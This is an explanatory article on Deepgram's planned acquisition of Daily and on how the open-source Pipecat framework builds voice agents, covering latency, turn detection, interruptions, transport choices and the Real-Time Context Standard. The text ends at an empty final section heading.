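# Deepgram's acquisition of Daily and the future of the open-source framework Pipecat

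## What did Deepgram and Daily announce?

On 29 October 2026 Deepgram, a company that sells software for recognising and generating speech, announced that it was acquiring Daily, a smaller company that carries live audio and video over the internet. Daily also makes Pipecat, a free framework that developers use to build voice agents, which are programs that hold a spoken conversation with a person and can carry out tasks during it. Deepgram made the announcement on the day of its first conference, Deepgram Speak, in San Francisco.

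Pipecat works with many companies' models that compete with Deepgram's, and developers who chose it for that reason now have to ask whether it will continue to do so. Deepgram (2026) promised that Pipecat would keep its existing open-source licence and remain "vendor neutral" (working equally well with competing companies' products and favouring none). It also promised that an independent Pipecat Foundation would be part of the arrangement.

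### Voice agents, frameworks and open source

Suppose someone calls a restaurant and asks its voice agent to move Friday's table from seven o'clock to eight. In the usual design, three models handle the request in turn. First, a speech-to-text model transcribes the caller's speech. A language model, the kind behind text chatbots, then uses the transcript to determine what the agent says or does next. In this case, it queries the restaurant's booking system to check whether a table is free at eight. One is, so it changes the booking and writes a short confirmation, which a text-to-speech model turns into audio for the caller.

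All of this has to happen fast enough to feel like talking. Scott Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive and co-founder, told the trade publication SiliconANGLE (2026) that the response has to come within 500 milliseconds. Pipecat also supports agents that use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and outputs audio.

Besides the three models, a working agent needs code to collect the audio from the phone line, pass each model's output to the next, and stop the agent from talking when the caller interrupts. This code is much the same for every voice agent, so developers would rather not rewrite it each time. A framework is reusable code that handles these common tasks, so the restaurant's developer writes only what is particular to the restaurant, such as its opening hours and its rules for large parties.

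Pipecat is a framework of this kind for the Python programming language. Developers can choose which models to use with it, and the project's package page lists 25 services for speech-to-text, 26 for language models and 32 for text-to-speech. Deepgram is listed for both speech-to-text and text-to-speech, alongside rivals such as AssemblyAI and ElevenLabs. Switching suppliers is "usually one line of code", according to Pipecat's home page.

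Software is open source when its makers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Pipecat uses the BSD 2-Clause licence, which the companies call "BSD V2". It allows all of this, including selling the result, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Both a restaurant chain building a booking agent and a direct competitor of Deepgram can use Pipecat without paying Daily for the code.

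Although the code is free, developers still have to run their voice agents somewhere and often have to pay for the models. Daily sells the use of its network and a service called Pipecat Cloud, which AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes as managed deployment and scaling for Pipecat agents. Developers can also run the same agent code on their own machines. The promise about the licence covers the framework, not Daily's commercial products, so Deepgram will be free to price the network and Pipecat Cloud as it likes.

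### The terms

Kwindla Hultman Kramer, Daily's co-founder and chief executive, gave the details in a post on Daily's blog, and Ivan Mehta covered the deal the same day for the news site TechCrunch. *Deepgram buys Pipecat maker Daily and keeps the voice AI framework open* (Dina, 2026) draws on both.

Neither company disclosed the price. Without it, outsiders can't begin to estimate how much Deepgram paid for Daily's customers and network, and how much for its central position in Pipecat, which anyone can use for free.

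Daily's team will join Deepgram, with Kramer as Head of Open Source. Everything Daily offers today will stay on sale, Kramer wrote, and Deepgram will take over customer support and further development. Deepgram will also invest in Pipecat's development and community. It is making Pipecat the core of its new voice products, called Voice Agent Platform, which also use Deepgram's speech models and Daily's network.

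Dina reported that Kramer assured Daily's customers and Pipecat's users that "nothing will change". This fits the announced terms if it means that existing products will stay on sale and existing code will keep working. It cannot be literally true, because the Daily engineers who maintain Pipecat will work for a company that sells two of the three kinds of model Pipecat connects and whose own flagship product will depend on the framework. It is unclear whether this change will matter to anyone else.

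Deepgram wrote that the companies "are establishing" the foundation with many of the organisations that use Pipecat and contribute to it. On the same day, Mark Backman, one of Pipecat's maintainers, wrote on X that "We've formed the Pipecat Foundation", with competitors of Deepgram among its members. *Why Deepgram’s acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal* (Mehta, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on voice AI, reproduced the post. The two statements do not quite agree on whether the foundation already existed on 29 October.

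At the same event, Deepgram also introduced the Real-Time Context Standard, an open protocol developed with the Pipecat team for passing tone and other audio context between models.

Deepgram called Pipecat the world's most popular open-source framework for voice agents, and called the combined product the "first complete, production-ready, open stack" for conversational voice AI. Both claims deserve skepticism, because LiveKit, at least, is a serious rival on both counts. It also offers an open-source agent framework, along with a global network to run it on, and Deepgram's own page about technology partners credited LiveKit with more than 300,000 developers. That number covers LiveKit as a whole, so it does not prove that its agent framework has more users than Pipecat. Kramer's figures for Pipecat, more than 200 integrations and almost 400 contributors, do not settle the matter either,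 because they measure how much people have built into the framework rather than how many use it. The claim to be "first" depends on what a complete stack must include. Deepgram makes its own speech models, but developers could already use them through LiveKit.

### The two companies

Stephenson and Noah Shutty, who had worked on dark matter at the University of Michigan, founded Deepgram after building a tool to find particular moments in hundreds of hours of their own recordings, according to AI Engineer. The company went through Y Combinator, the start-up programme and investor, in 2016. Since then it has mainly sold speech models, which other companies call over the internet or run on their own machines. It started with transcription, then added text-to-speech and later the Voice Agent API, which combines speech-to-text, text-to-speech and the link to a language model in one service.

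In January 2026 Deepgram raised $130m at a valuation of $1.3bn (Deepgram, 2026). The investment firm AVP led the round, and the other investors included large software companies or their venture arms, such as Twilio, SAP and ServiceNow. On the day it announced the funding, Deepgram also announced that it had bought OfOne, which makes voice ordering systems for drive-through restaurants, so Daily is at least its second acquisition of the year.

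Daily was also founded in 2016 and went through Y Combinator that year. Its first product was hardware. It later moved into software, and in 2019 it opened a self-service video interface for developers, according to the vendor profile in BlogGeek.me's *Choosing a WebRTC API Platform* (2022). WebRTC is an open standard for sending live audio and video over the internet with little delay. Getting it to work well across every browser and phone is tedious, so Daily sold developers a way to add video calls to their own websites or apps without doing that work themselves.

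Language models then gave the company a second use for the same skills, because a conversation between a person and a machine needs quick, reliable audio just as a video call does. Pipecat "started life" inside Daily, according to Cerebral Valley's *Daily & swyx* (2025), an interview with Kramer. Kramer told Mehta that Daily decided early on to make Pipecat open source because it wanted many people to work out the problems of voice AI together. By Kramer's count, eighteen engineers built the framework, a small part of the company if Y Combinator's company profile, *Daily*, correctly lists the headcount as 126.

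After its $15m Series A round, Daily put its total funding at $22m. It raised another $40m in November 2021, in a round led by Renegade Partners, and Daily (2021) then gave the total as more than $60m. At the time of the Deepgram deal, TechCrunch, citing PitchBook data, put the total at more than $62m, which is the sum of the earlier $22m and the $40m round. Daily therefore seems to have raised little or nothing from investors in the five years before it agreed to join Deepgram. Deepgram's January round alone was about twice what Daily had raised in total.

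Deepgram has powered the transcription in Daily's products since 2019, Kramer wrote. Y Combinator and the investment firm Tiger Global have invested in both companies. Before the deal, Deepgram already described itself as "the recommended speech provider inside the Daily ecosystem", and Daily customers could turn on live transcription by pasting a Deepgram key into one setting. While Daily's hosted calling products favoured Deepgram, Pipecat supported both Deepgram's models and those of its competitors, and Deepgram has promised to preserve that arrangement.

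### Has the deal closed?

As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that Deepgram's acquisition of Daily had closed. In an acquisition, the parties normally sign an agreement first. Once they have met its conditions, the deal closes and ownership passes to the buyer, which can happen the same day or months later.

On 29 October, Deepgram wrote that it "is acquiring" Daily and that Daily's team "will join" after the acquisition, which suggests the deal was still in progress. By contrast, when Deepgram bought OfOne in January, it wrote that the OfOne team "has joined" and that the technology was already part of a Deepgram product.

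Other statements from those days were less precise about whether the acquisition had closed. On 29 October, Kramer wrote on X that "My title at Deepgram is" Head of Open Source, as if already in the job. Four days later, Mehta treated the acquisition as something Deepgram had done, but then discussed what having Daily in the organisation "would" allow. Neither was addressing the deal's legal status, and neither gave a closing date.

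Later evidence suggests the deal was still pending. On 23 November, the banner on Pipecat's home page still read that the team "is joining Deepgram", and the page still listed Daily as the maintainer. On 26 November, Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, was still referring to the "planned Daily acquisition". The next day, AI Engineer described a "planned platform" that "would combine" the two companies' technology.

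None of this is strong evidence. Outside profiles mostly follow the original announcement, and private companies can close a deal without announcing it, so the sale may have gone through in November without anyone updating the banner. But the announcement alone doesn't show that the deal is complete either.

Work on Pipecat continued in the meantime, and version 1.16.0 came out on 12 November. Daily remains a separate company until the deal closes, and Deepgram's assurances about Pipecat describe how it intends to act as an owner.

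## How do Pipecat and Daily's network make a spoken conversation work?

Pipecat coordinates a voice agent's models, and Daily's network carries its audio. Developers often use the two together, but either works without the other.

Suppose a customer asks the voice agent on a restaurant's website, "Are you open on Sunday evening, and could I bring my dog?" The developer has included the opening hours and dog policy in the language model's instructions, so the agent can reply without looking anything up.

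### From question to reply

At its core, a Pipecat agent is a list of components. The developer puts them in the order in which data should pass through them, and Pipecat connects them into a pipeline. The standard example in Pipecat's *Pipeline & Frame Processing* has seven components:

1. The transport input receives the customer's audio from the browser and passes it on in small slices.
2. The speech-to-text component turns the audio into a transcript.
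3. The user aggregator collects the pieces of transcript until the customer has finished, then adds the whole question to the stored record of the conversation, known as the context.
4. The language model takes in the context and writes a reply.
5. The text-to-speech component turns the reply into audio.
6. The transport output sends that audio to the browser.
7. The assistant aggregator adds the reply to the context.

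A language model needs the context because it keeps no memory between requests. If the customer then asks "What about Monday?", Pipecat has to send the earlier question and reply along with the new one. This gets expensive in long conversations, because every turn repeats all the turns before it. *Voice AI & Voice Agents*, a guide that some of Pipecat's maintainers last updated in May 2025, put the language model's cost for a 30-minute conversation at roughly 100 times that of a three-minute one, unless the developer shortens the history.

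Everything in the pipeline travels in frames, which are small units of data or control, such as a slice of audio or a piece of text. Pipecat calls the components frame processors. Each one receives frames from the one before it, works on the kinds it is built to handle and passes frames on to the next. The speech-to-text processor, for example, takes in audio frames and puts out transcription frames.

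Because processors pass frames along instead of using them up, several can work from the same data. A developer can record conversations by adding a recorder at the end of the pipeline, which receives the same audio as the speech-to-text model. A restaurant with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking customers can split the pipeline into two branches, each with a filter and a voice for one language.

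The common format is also why changing suppliers takes so little code. One company's speech-to-text processor outputs the same kind of frame as another's, so the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. A drawback of this design is that the language model normally receives only the customer's words, without the tone of voice.

Pipecat sorts frames into three classes. Data frames carry the content of the conversation, such as transcripts and audio for playback. Control frames mark points in that content, such as the start of a reply or the end of the session. Data and control frames share a queue, and each processor handles them in order. If the developer's code queues the word "Goodbye!" and then a control frame that shuts the pipeline down, the agent says goodbye before it hangs up.

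System frames have their own priority queue because they carry things that can't wait, such as incoming audio, errors and the signal that the customer has started to talk over the agent. An interruption clears most of the waiting data and control frames but keeps the system frames.

Most frames travel downstream, from the customer's microphone towards the loudspeaker, but frames can also travel upstream. For instance, the user aggregator, near the middle of the pipeline, sends the interruption signal in both directions because processors on either side may need to stop what they are doing.

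### Streaming and the latency budget

The seven components run at the same time. The speech-to-text model transcribes while the customer is still talking. The language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text-to-speech model can start as soon as it has the first sentence. The customer may hear about Sunday's opening hours while the language model is still writing the part about the dog.

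How much time streaming saves depends on the length of the reply. *Voice AI & Voice Agents* breaks a typical exchange into 16 steps, which add up to 993 milliseconds between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply. The middle column below groups those steps. The right-hand column illustrates how the same exchange would run without streaming, where each stage waits for the previous one to finish.

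| Stage | With streaming (ms) | Without streaming, illustrative (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone to agent | 114 | 114 |
| Transcribing the question and detecting its end | 300 | 800 |
| Language model | 350 | 650 |
| Collecting a first sentence | 20 | 0 |
| Text-to-speech | 120 | 2,000 |
| Agent to loudspeaker | 89 | 89 |
| **Total** | **993** | **3,653** |

The illustration assumes a five-second question and an eight-second reply of about 30 tokens. The speech-to-text model starts only when the question is over and transcribes ten times faster than speech, so it adds 500 milliseconds. The language model takes 350 milliseconds to begin its reply and, at 100 tokens a second, another 300 to finish. The illustration also assumes that text-to-speech takes two seconds to generate eight seconds of audio, as in an example from moq.dev's *OpenAI's WebRTC Problem* (2026).

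On these assumptions, streaming cuts the wait from more than three and a half seconds to about one. It saves more time on longer replies, because only the first sentence has to be ready before the reply begins. A 16-second reply would take almost six seconds to begin without streaming, but about one second with it.

The 20 milliseconds that the published budget allows for the opening sentence looks optimistic. At 100 tokens a second, a language model writes two tokens in that time, enough for a one-word reply such as "Yes." A ten-token sentence would take about 100 milliseconds.

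Even so, the total is close to an independent estimate. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) sets a target of 1,115 milliseconds for a newly launched agent and an upper limit of 1,400. Of the 1,115, speech-to-text takes 350, the language model 375 and text-to-speech 100. Moving audio between the user and the models takes most of the rest.

Pipecat's documentation gives a lower figure, 500–800 milliseconds for "typical voice interactions". NVIDIA's *What end-to-end latency should I target for a conversational voice agent* (2026) reports a time within that range, about 790 milliseconds, for the company's own voice agent design running a single conversation. The maintainers had demonstrated Pipecat agents at 500 milliseconds, but only by running every model in the same cluster of graphics processors, which their *Voice AI & Voice Agents* describes as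 expensive and not widely used. It calls 800 milliseconds "challenging, though not impossible" to achieve consistently with the language models of the time. In 2025, at least, the documentation's range described good agents better than typical ones, though models may have become faster since.

The documentation may also be using a different interval. It doesn't define where the interval begins and ends, and *Voice AI & Voice Agents* warns that providers often quote the time their servers take instead of the time the user waits. Without the 203 milliseconds for microphones, loudspeakers, audio encoding and the network, the guide's budget comes to 790 milliseconds, just inside the documentation's range.

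According to Deepgram's guide to voice agents, users' willingness to engage begins to drop when the delay reaches 600 milliseconds, and falls more steeply between 700 and 800. By any of these latency budgets, an ordinary agent already takes longer than 600 milliseconds, well over the 500 that Stephenson gave as the requirement.

The wait gets longer when the agent has to look something up. If the customer asks for a table, the language model must first write a request to the booking system. Streaming doesn't help here because the agent can't act on a partial request. In one example from *Voice AI & Voice Agents*, writing the request takes a second and the spoken reply takes another 450 milliseconds to begin, not counting the booking system's response time. The guide suggests that the agent say it's checking, as a human receptionist would.

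### Deciding when the customer has finished

Part of the wait comes from judging whether the customer has finished speaking, not from computing speed. The customer might say "Are you open on Sunday evening", pause to think, and then add "and could I bring my dog?" If the agent replies at the pause, it talks over the second half of the question, but if it always waits for a long silence, every reply is slow.

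The simplest way to decide when the agent should reply is to wait for a fixed length of silence and accept some mistakes. A small voice activity detection model labels each slice of audio as speech or not speech, and the agent replies once there has been no speech for that long. Twilio puts the usual setting at around 500 milliseconds. In May 2025, Pipecat's default was 800 milliseconds.

Pipecat now waits for only 200 milliseconds of silence before running a second model, Smart Turn, which estimates whether the speaker has finished. Smart Turn is open source, comes with Pipecat's standard installation, and runs on an ordinary processor. It works from the audio and doesn't need a transcript, according to the description of an earlier version, *Smart Turn v2*. It can therefore detect a drawn-out "evening" that suggests the speaker has more to say.

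Developers can also add a check on the words. The example in Pipecat's documentation is "I'd go to Japan because I love", which might sound finished to a model that uses only the audio but is obviously incomplete as a sentence. The turn then ends only when both checks indicate that the speaker has finished. If nothing else ends the turn, Pipecat closes it after five seconds so that the conversation doesn't get stuck.

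By default, Pipecat also waits for the transcript to arrive, which Pipecat's *User Turn Strategies* describes as usually the largest and most variable part of the delay. The 200 milliseconds of silence and Smart Turn's calculation both happen while the transcript is on its way. As Pipecat gets better at judging pauses, the agent's speed therefore depends more on the supplier of speech-to-text, which is Deepgram's oldest business.

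According to Twilio, models like Smart Turn usually shorten the wait for an agent's reply, but when one wrongly predicts that the speaker will continue, the agent stays silent until a timer runs out. Twilio lists accents, irregular pacing and non-standard grammar among the causes of these errors. The same customers are therefore likely to get slow replies repeatedly, even if the typical customer waits less, and a developer who looks only at median latency would miss this.

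Some speech-to-text models, including Deepgram's Flux, detect the end of a turn themselves, and Pipecat can use their detection instead of its own. With speech-to-speech services such as OpenAI's Realtime or Google's Gemini Live, the provider also detects interruptions, and Pipecat mainly carries the audio and stops the playback.

Turn detection may also become unnecessary. OpenAI "deleted" it in its GPT-Live-1 model, according to BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built*. The conversation runs as a continuous stream, with speaking and thinking on separate tracks, and BlogGeek.me argues that developers can't add this design to a pipeline. Pipecat has moved some way in the same direction. Its current release includes an example in which a fast voice model keeps talking while a slower model works in the background. But if models that listen and speak continuously become the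 norm, Smart Turn and the rules around it will be much less valuable.

### Handling interruptions

Say the agent replies, "We're open until ten on Sunday. Dogs are welcome on the terrace, but we can't have them in the dining room." The customer interrupts after the word "terrace" to ask for a table. By then the language model has probably written the whole reply, and the pipeline may hold several seconds of speech that the customer hasn't heard. If the agent plays it, they will both be talking at once.

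According to Pipecat's documentation, the user aggregator then sends an interruption frame in both directions. Because this is a system frame, it doesn't wait behind the queued speech. Each processor cancels its current work and discards its waiting data and control frames. The language model stops generating text, the text-to-speech service stops synthesising, and the transport output discards the audio it hasn't played, so the agent falls silent almost at once.

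Pipecat keeps a few frames, including the result of a function call, such as a confirmation from the booking system. Discarding that confirmation could leave the restaurant with a booking that the agent has no record of.

The context should also include only the part of the reply that was played. If Pipecat stored the whole reply, the language model would respond as if the customer already knew about the dining room, and the agent might not mention the rule again. To prevent this, the transport output releases the reply's text in step with the audio, and the assistant aggregator comes after it, at the end of the pipeline, so that it stores only the released text. In this case the stored reply ends at "terrace".

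To do this well, Pipecat needs the text-to-speech service to report when it speaks each word, which not every service did in 2025. LiveKit's framework estimates how much of the reply the user has heard. The estimate can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English, according to LiveKit's *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*. Deepgram's Flux text-to-speech model returns the exact text it spoke before the interruption.

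Deciding what counts as an interruption is harder. By default, the agent stops after a fifth of a second of any sound that resembles speech. This can be a cough, a television in the background or the agent's own voice leaking from the loudspeaker into the microphone. If no words follow, Pipecat runs the language model again so the agent can either carry on from where it stopped or ask the customer to repeat what they said.

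People also say "uh-huh" to show that they're listening, and an agent that stops each time is tiring to talk to. A developer can require a minimum of, say, three words before the agent stops talking, but then it won't stop for a customer who says only "stop". Pipecat also supports a model from the audio company Krisp that estimates whether a sound is a real attempt to interrupt. If the agent must finish an introduction, the developer can have it ignore the customer's audio until the introduction is over.

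### Why WebRTC?

All of this depends on audio arriving promptly over the internet, which carries data in small packets and sometimes loses them. Web pages use TCP, a set of rules that guarantees every packet will arrive in the right order. If a packet goes missing, TCP has it sent again and holds back everything behind it until it arrives. The wait is worthwhile for a web page because readers need all of its text.

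In a conversation, it usually isn't worth waiting for lost audio. If a packet containing part of the word "Sunday" goes missing, TCP delays the rest of the question until the replacement arrives. WebRTC normally uses UDP, a simpler set of rules that doesn't wait. WebRTC's audio format can often reconstruct or disguise a short gap, and according to Pipecat's documentation, a brief gap sounds far better than a stutter. WebRTC also includes echo cancellation, which keeps most of the agent's own voice out of the microphone and so prevents some of the false interruptions described above.

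The main alternative for voice agents is the WebSocket, a two-way connection that runs over TCP. Pipecat's documentation recommends sending audio over it only between servers, where the network is stable.

OpenAI also uses WebRTC for its voice products. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) says the most important property for AI is that audio arrives as a continuous stream, so an agent can start transcribing and reasoning before the user has finished speaking.

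Luke Curley, who built WebRTC servers at Twitch and Discord, replied to OpenAI on moq.dev that WebRTC is a poor fit for voice agents. It drops audio to keep the delay short, and an agent that misses part of a question gives a bad answer. Curley would rather wait an extra 200 milliseconds for the whole question. An agent can also produce speech faster than anyone can listen to it, so it could send several seconds of its reply ahead for the user's device to store in case the network falters. WebRTC prevents this because it plays audio more or less as it arrives. Curley also counts at least eight round trips to set up a WebRTC connection, compared with one for QUIC, a newer protocol. Curley recommends starting with WebSockets and moving to QUIC later.

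Curley has a point about the question. A missing word can do more harm when software acts on the speech than when a friend on a video call can guess or ask. But 200 milliseconds is a fifth of the whole time budget, and language models can correct many transcription errors from the rest of the conversation. Storing several seconds of the reply on the customer's device would also leave more audio to clear when the customer interrupts. Comparing how accurately agents understand speech over the two kinds of connection on a bad network would settle the disagreement, but neither Curley nor OpenAI did this.

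OpenAI isn't especially attached to WebRTC either. Zhang told WebRTC.ventures (2026) that the protocol is "just the means to solving this problem". Pipecat now supports both WebRTC and Media over QUIC, the kind of transport that Curley's site promotes.

In 2025, according to *Voice AI & Voice Agents*, most commercial voice agents talked to people by phone. The phone company carries the call to a provider such as Twilio, which typically passes the audio to Pipecat over a WebSocket between two servers. WebRTC matters most for agents in browsers and mobile apps.

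### What do Daily's network and Pipecat Cloud add?

WebRTC can't shorten the distance audio has to travel, so Daily keeps servers near most users. It runs about 75 points of presence, places where a user's audio can enter its network, across ten regions of the world. According to Daily's *You don’t need a WebRTC server for your voice agents*, the median delay to reach the nearest one is 13 milliseconds. From there, the audio travels between Daily's servers over private links, which are faster and steadier than long routes over the public internet. Daily calls this mesh routing because each server can pass audio directly to any other. The network runs Daily's own software on Amazon's cloud infrastructure.

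In an example from *Voice AI & Voice Agents*, a packet takes about 140 milliseconds to travel over the public internet from a user in the UK to a server in Northern California and back. The same trip takes about 115 milliseconds through a nearby entry point and a private link, a saving of 25 milliseconds, or 2.5 per cent of a one-second latency budget.

The larger benefit is probably consistency. Packets that arrive at irregular intervals have to wait in a buffer before playback so that the agent's speech doesn't break up. More irregular arrivals require a longer buffer, which adds a delay that everyone hears. Private links make long routes more regular, but the guide gives no figures for this, so it is hard to say how much a typical customer would notice.

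Moving the agent often helps more. With a server in London, the same British user would have a round trip of about 15 milliseconds. But this doesn't shorten the path between the agent and its models, which may still be far away. In May 2025 Deepgram had no model servers outside the United States, and the first words of a transcript took about 250 milliseconds for users in Europe, compared with 150 for American users.

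Pipecat Cloud hosts the agent. Daily includes use of its network at no extra charge, along with the Smart Turn model and Krisp's noise reduction and voice isolation. Smart Turn adds little to the package because every copy of Pipecat already has it. Krisp's models add more, since they remove other people's voices from the customer's audio, which helps in an airport or a living room with the television on, and Krisp charges companies for them separately, under licences that *Voice AI & Voice Agents* describes as "not inexpensive".

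So a restaurant chain on Pipecat Cloud pays mainly for someone else to keep its agents running, and also gets a good network and cleaner audio. Its agents still use the same pipeline as the free code.

### Doing without Daily

Pipecat's free alternative is the SmallWebRTC transport, which connects the user's browser directly to the agent. Pipecat's *SmallWebRTCTransport* says it is open source and doesn't depend on any other infrastructure. Pipecat's starter projects use it by default, and Deepgram's tutorial for Pipecat also uses a direct WebRTC connection. The developer needs accounts for the models but doesn't need one with Daily.

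Daily itself argues that most developers who run their own agents should connect users to them directly. Routing the conversation through the developer's own WebRTC servers adds 10 to 100 milliseconds, unless those servers have private links like Daily's. A direct connection only works for one person and one agent, so a call with several people needs a server. Daily also recommends servers for video.

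The advice on scale is inconsistent. Pipecat's documentation recommends SmallWebRTC for self-hosted agents but warns against it for more than "a handful of concurrent sessions". Daily's post has no such warning and recommends direct connections even to companies with substantial traffic, if they want to run their own infrastructure. A company planning thousands of simultaneous conversations should probably run its own tests.

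Developers can also use Pipecat with two of Daily's competitors, Vonage and LiveKit, whose software they can run themselves or rent as a service. Pipecat 1.16.0, released two weeks after Deepgram announced the deal, still included both. Pipecat's documentation also lists a transport for WhatsApp voice calls and connections to the phone providers Twilio, Telnyx, Plivo and Exotel. A few add-ons do depend on Daily, such as the video avatars from Beyond Presence and LemonSlice, which use its transport.

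Changing transports on the server takes a few lines of code and leaves the pipeline unchanged. The restaurant's website has to change as well, because the browser and the agent must use matching transports. If customers have already installed a phone app, the restaurant has to release an update and support both transports until most of them have updated.

LiveKit argues that the choice of transport is less open than it looks, because Pipecat's main contributors work at Daily and so the Daily transport gets "first-class support while others may lag behind". LiveKit sells a competing network and has a commercial interest in saying this. But Pipecat's own documentation labels only Daily's transport "Recommended for production", even though it describes LiveKit's as production-grade too.

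## What is the Real-Time Context Standard announced with the deal?

The Real-Time Context Standard (RCS) is a protocol for passing information about how a person sounds from one model in a voice agent to the next. It addresses a weakness of cascaded systems, voice agents like the restaurant's that chain separate speech-to-text, language and text-to-speech models.

### What a transcript leaves out

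Suppose a customer phones the restaurant about a surprise party. The guest of honour is in the next room, so the customer whispers, "Can you bring the cake out at nine?" The speech-to-text model transcribes the question, and Pipecat passes the text to the language model. The text doesn't show that the customer whispered, or that the whisper made "nine" hard to tell from "five". The agent will probably answer in its usual cheerful voice and confirm a time that may be wrong.

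Deepgram says the lost information includes tone, who is speaking, and what is happening in the background. If someone else in the room says "No, ten", the language model may treat it as a correction from the customer.

Deepgram's chief executive, Scott Stephenson, had been describing this problem for at least two years. In a conference talk, *Giving a Voice to AI Agents* (Stephenson, 2024), he guessed that voice agents failed to understand the speaker properly in 10 or 20 per cent of turns. He gave no data to support the guess, and speech models have changed since.

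The remedy proposed in the talk was to pass context from each model to the next and carry it into later turns. The speech-to-text model would receive the earlier turns, or even documents and images, to help it transcribe the next one. It would then send the speaker's mood and pace to the language model along with the words. The language model would send the text-to-speech model instructions to speak softly or slowly, and the text-to-speech model would send back information about how the result had sounded, for use in the next turn. Stephenson expected developers to build systems this way within a year, which was too optimistic.

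### Would a speech-to-speech model solve the problem?

A speech-to-speech model receives the customer's audio directly, so the whisper isn't lost in a transcript. It also controls its own tone of voice. LiveKit offers a setting for more expressive speech only in cascaded agents, because speech-to-speech models already "handle expressive delivery natively".

Stephenson objects that these models give developers less control. They are expressive, Stephenson told Mehta, but "often miss the control and bring uncertainty". The 2024 talk used the example of a bank that wants very accurate speech-to-text and is willing to pay for a lot of computing power to get it. A small language model is enough because the agent handles only a few jobs, such as password resets. The voice should be expressive but calm, and always the same. With three models, the bank can choose and pay for each separately.

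Part of this argument is out of date. Developers using OpenAI's Realtime service can turn off automatic replies and use their own code to control when the model speaks. They can also set how long the agent waits before prompting a silent caller. Twilio's *How to Build a Voice AI Agent with OpenAI's GPT-Live* covers phone agents that can call outside tools, as the restaurant's agent does when it queries the booking system. When Pipecat pairs a fast voice model with a slower one, the slower one runs the tools, so the bank could still choose which model resets the passwords.

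Developers therefore have a fair amount of control over when a speech-to-speech agent replies and what it does, but less over what it says. In a cascaded system, the reply is text before the customer hears it, so the bank's code can block a sentence that promises a refund. With a model that produces audio directly, the bank has to hold back the audio to make the same check, which adds delay.

Speech-to-speech also offers a narrower choice of suppliers. Pipecat lists seven speech-to-speech services, while its separate lists of speech-to-text, language and text-to-speech services allow 20,800 combinations. With separate services, a developer who dislikes one voice can replace it without replacing everything else.

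Stephenson told Mehta that with RCS "you actually can have both" control and expressiveness, which is probably too strong. The label "whisper" contains far less information than the whispered audio. The sarcasm in a spoken "great" will reach the language model only if an earlier model detects it and the protocol can express it. The 2024 proposal allowed models to pass on the audio itself, or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its features), which could preserve more. Deepgram's published examples for RCS, a whisper and an unclear word, are much simpler.

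Developers also had more than two options before RCS. According to ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode*, the company's voice agents adapt to how users sound as well as what they say. The feature's text-to-speech model, Eleven v4 Turbo, came out a month before Deepgram's announcement. But the feature depends on that one model, whereas RCS is supposed to work across suppliers.

### The three kinds of metadata

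Metadata here means information that travels with the words. RCS defines three new kinds:

- details taken from the audio, for example that the customer whispered or that one word was unclear
- instructions that tell the language model what to do with those details
- guidance on how the agent should deliver its reply

The table follows the whispered question through the restaurant's agent. The notation is illustrative and isn't the standard's own.

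| Model | Receives without RCS | Receives with RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | The whispered audio | The whispered audio |
| Language model | "Can you bring the cake out at nine?" | The same words, plus `voice: whisper` and `unclear: nine`, plus the instructions "Ask about an unclear word if it affects the booking" and "Answer a whisper quietly" |
| Text-to-speech | "Of course! We'll bring the cake out at nine." | "Nine o'clock, is that right?" plus `delivery: whisper` |

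The unclear word is the easier of the two signals to obtain, because speech-to-text models already give each word a confidence score. In sample output from Deepgram's Nova-3 model, published by SLNG, a gateway service for speech models, "the" scores 0.998 and "quick" scores 0.995. A whispered "nine" might score 0.55. The score helps the customer only if it reaches the language model, along with some indication of what to do about it.

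A model has to detect whispering from the audio, because a confidence score doesn't reveal it. RCS can pass the result along but can't improve the detection. If the detector misclassifies a faint phone line as a whisper, the agent will lower its voice for a customer who may already be struggling to hear.

The restaurant can use instructions to control when the agent asks for clarification. Asking about every doubtful word would annoy customers and add a turn to the conversation each time, but if the agent never asks, the cake will sometimes come out at the wrong time. The restaurant can tell the language model to check doubtful times and party sizes but ignore doubts about "the". Language models don't always follow instructions, so the right reply is more likely but not guaranteed.

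RCS also looks narrower than Stephenson's 2024 proposal. None of RCS's three kinds of metadata is a report from the text-to-speech model on how the reply came out, and none gives the speech-to-text model the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation would help in the cake example. If the agent had just asked "Would you like it at eight or nine?", that question would be good evidence that the customer didn't say "five".

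### Why does the standard need adapters?

Deepgram says adapters translate the audio signals and delivery instructions, presumably into the form each company's models accept. This would be useful because text-to-speech companies have not agreed on how developers should request a whisper or a laugh.

LiveKit's *Making voice agents sound human with expressive mode* describes each company's tags as a separate "dialect". Fish Audio's model uses single words from a fixed list, while Inworld's uses free-form English such as "soft, with genuine care". Anam (2026), which makes video avatars, warns Pipecat developers that Cartesia's model barely changes its delivery when it gets an emotion tag it doesn't recognise. According to a LiveKit guide, Google's Gemini text-to-speech model may read the stage directions aloud, so the customer planning the surprise could hear the word "whisper".

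An adapter could pass the whisper instruction directly to Typecast, whose text-to-speech service for Pipecat has a whisper setting. For a voice that can't whisper, the adapter would have to request something close, such as soft speech, or drop the instruction. The sound of the reply will therefore depend on the supplier, even with a common standard.

LiveKit's framework already has a translation layer of this kind. It adds instructions to the language model's prompt that list the tags the chosen voice supports. The language model then writes tags into its reply, for example to mark a laugh or stress a word. Before the text reaches the text-to-speech model, the framework corrects badly formed tags and converts them into the format used by that model's supplier. It also removes the tags from the written transcript so that users don't see them.

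LiveKit found that when a text-to-speech model receives one sentence at a time, its emotion and pitch drift between sentences, a problem that could affect any such system. LiveKit therefore sends larger chunks, and reports that this adds no meaningful delay with a fast language model. Waiting for a second ten-token sentence would add about 100 milliseconds, a tenth of a one-second budget.

LiveKit's version covers models from five suppliers and works only through the company's own hosted service. It operates only between the language model and the text-to-speech model. It can make the agent sound sorry when a customer describes a cancelled flight, because the problem is clear from the words, but it doesn't pass on to the language model that a customer is whispering. RCS is more ambitious because it covers the customer's voice as well as the agent's.

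### How much of it exists?

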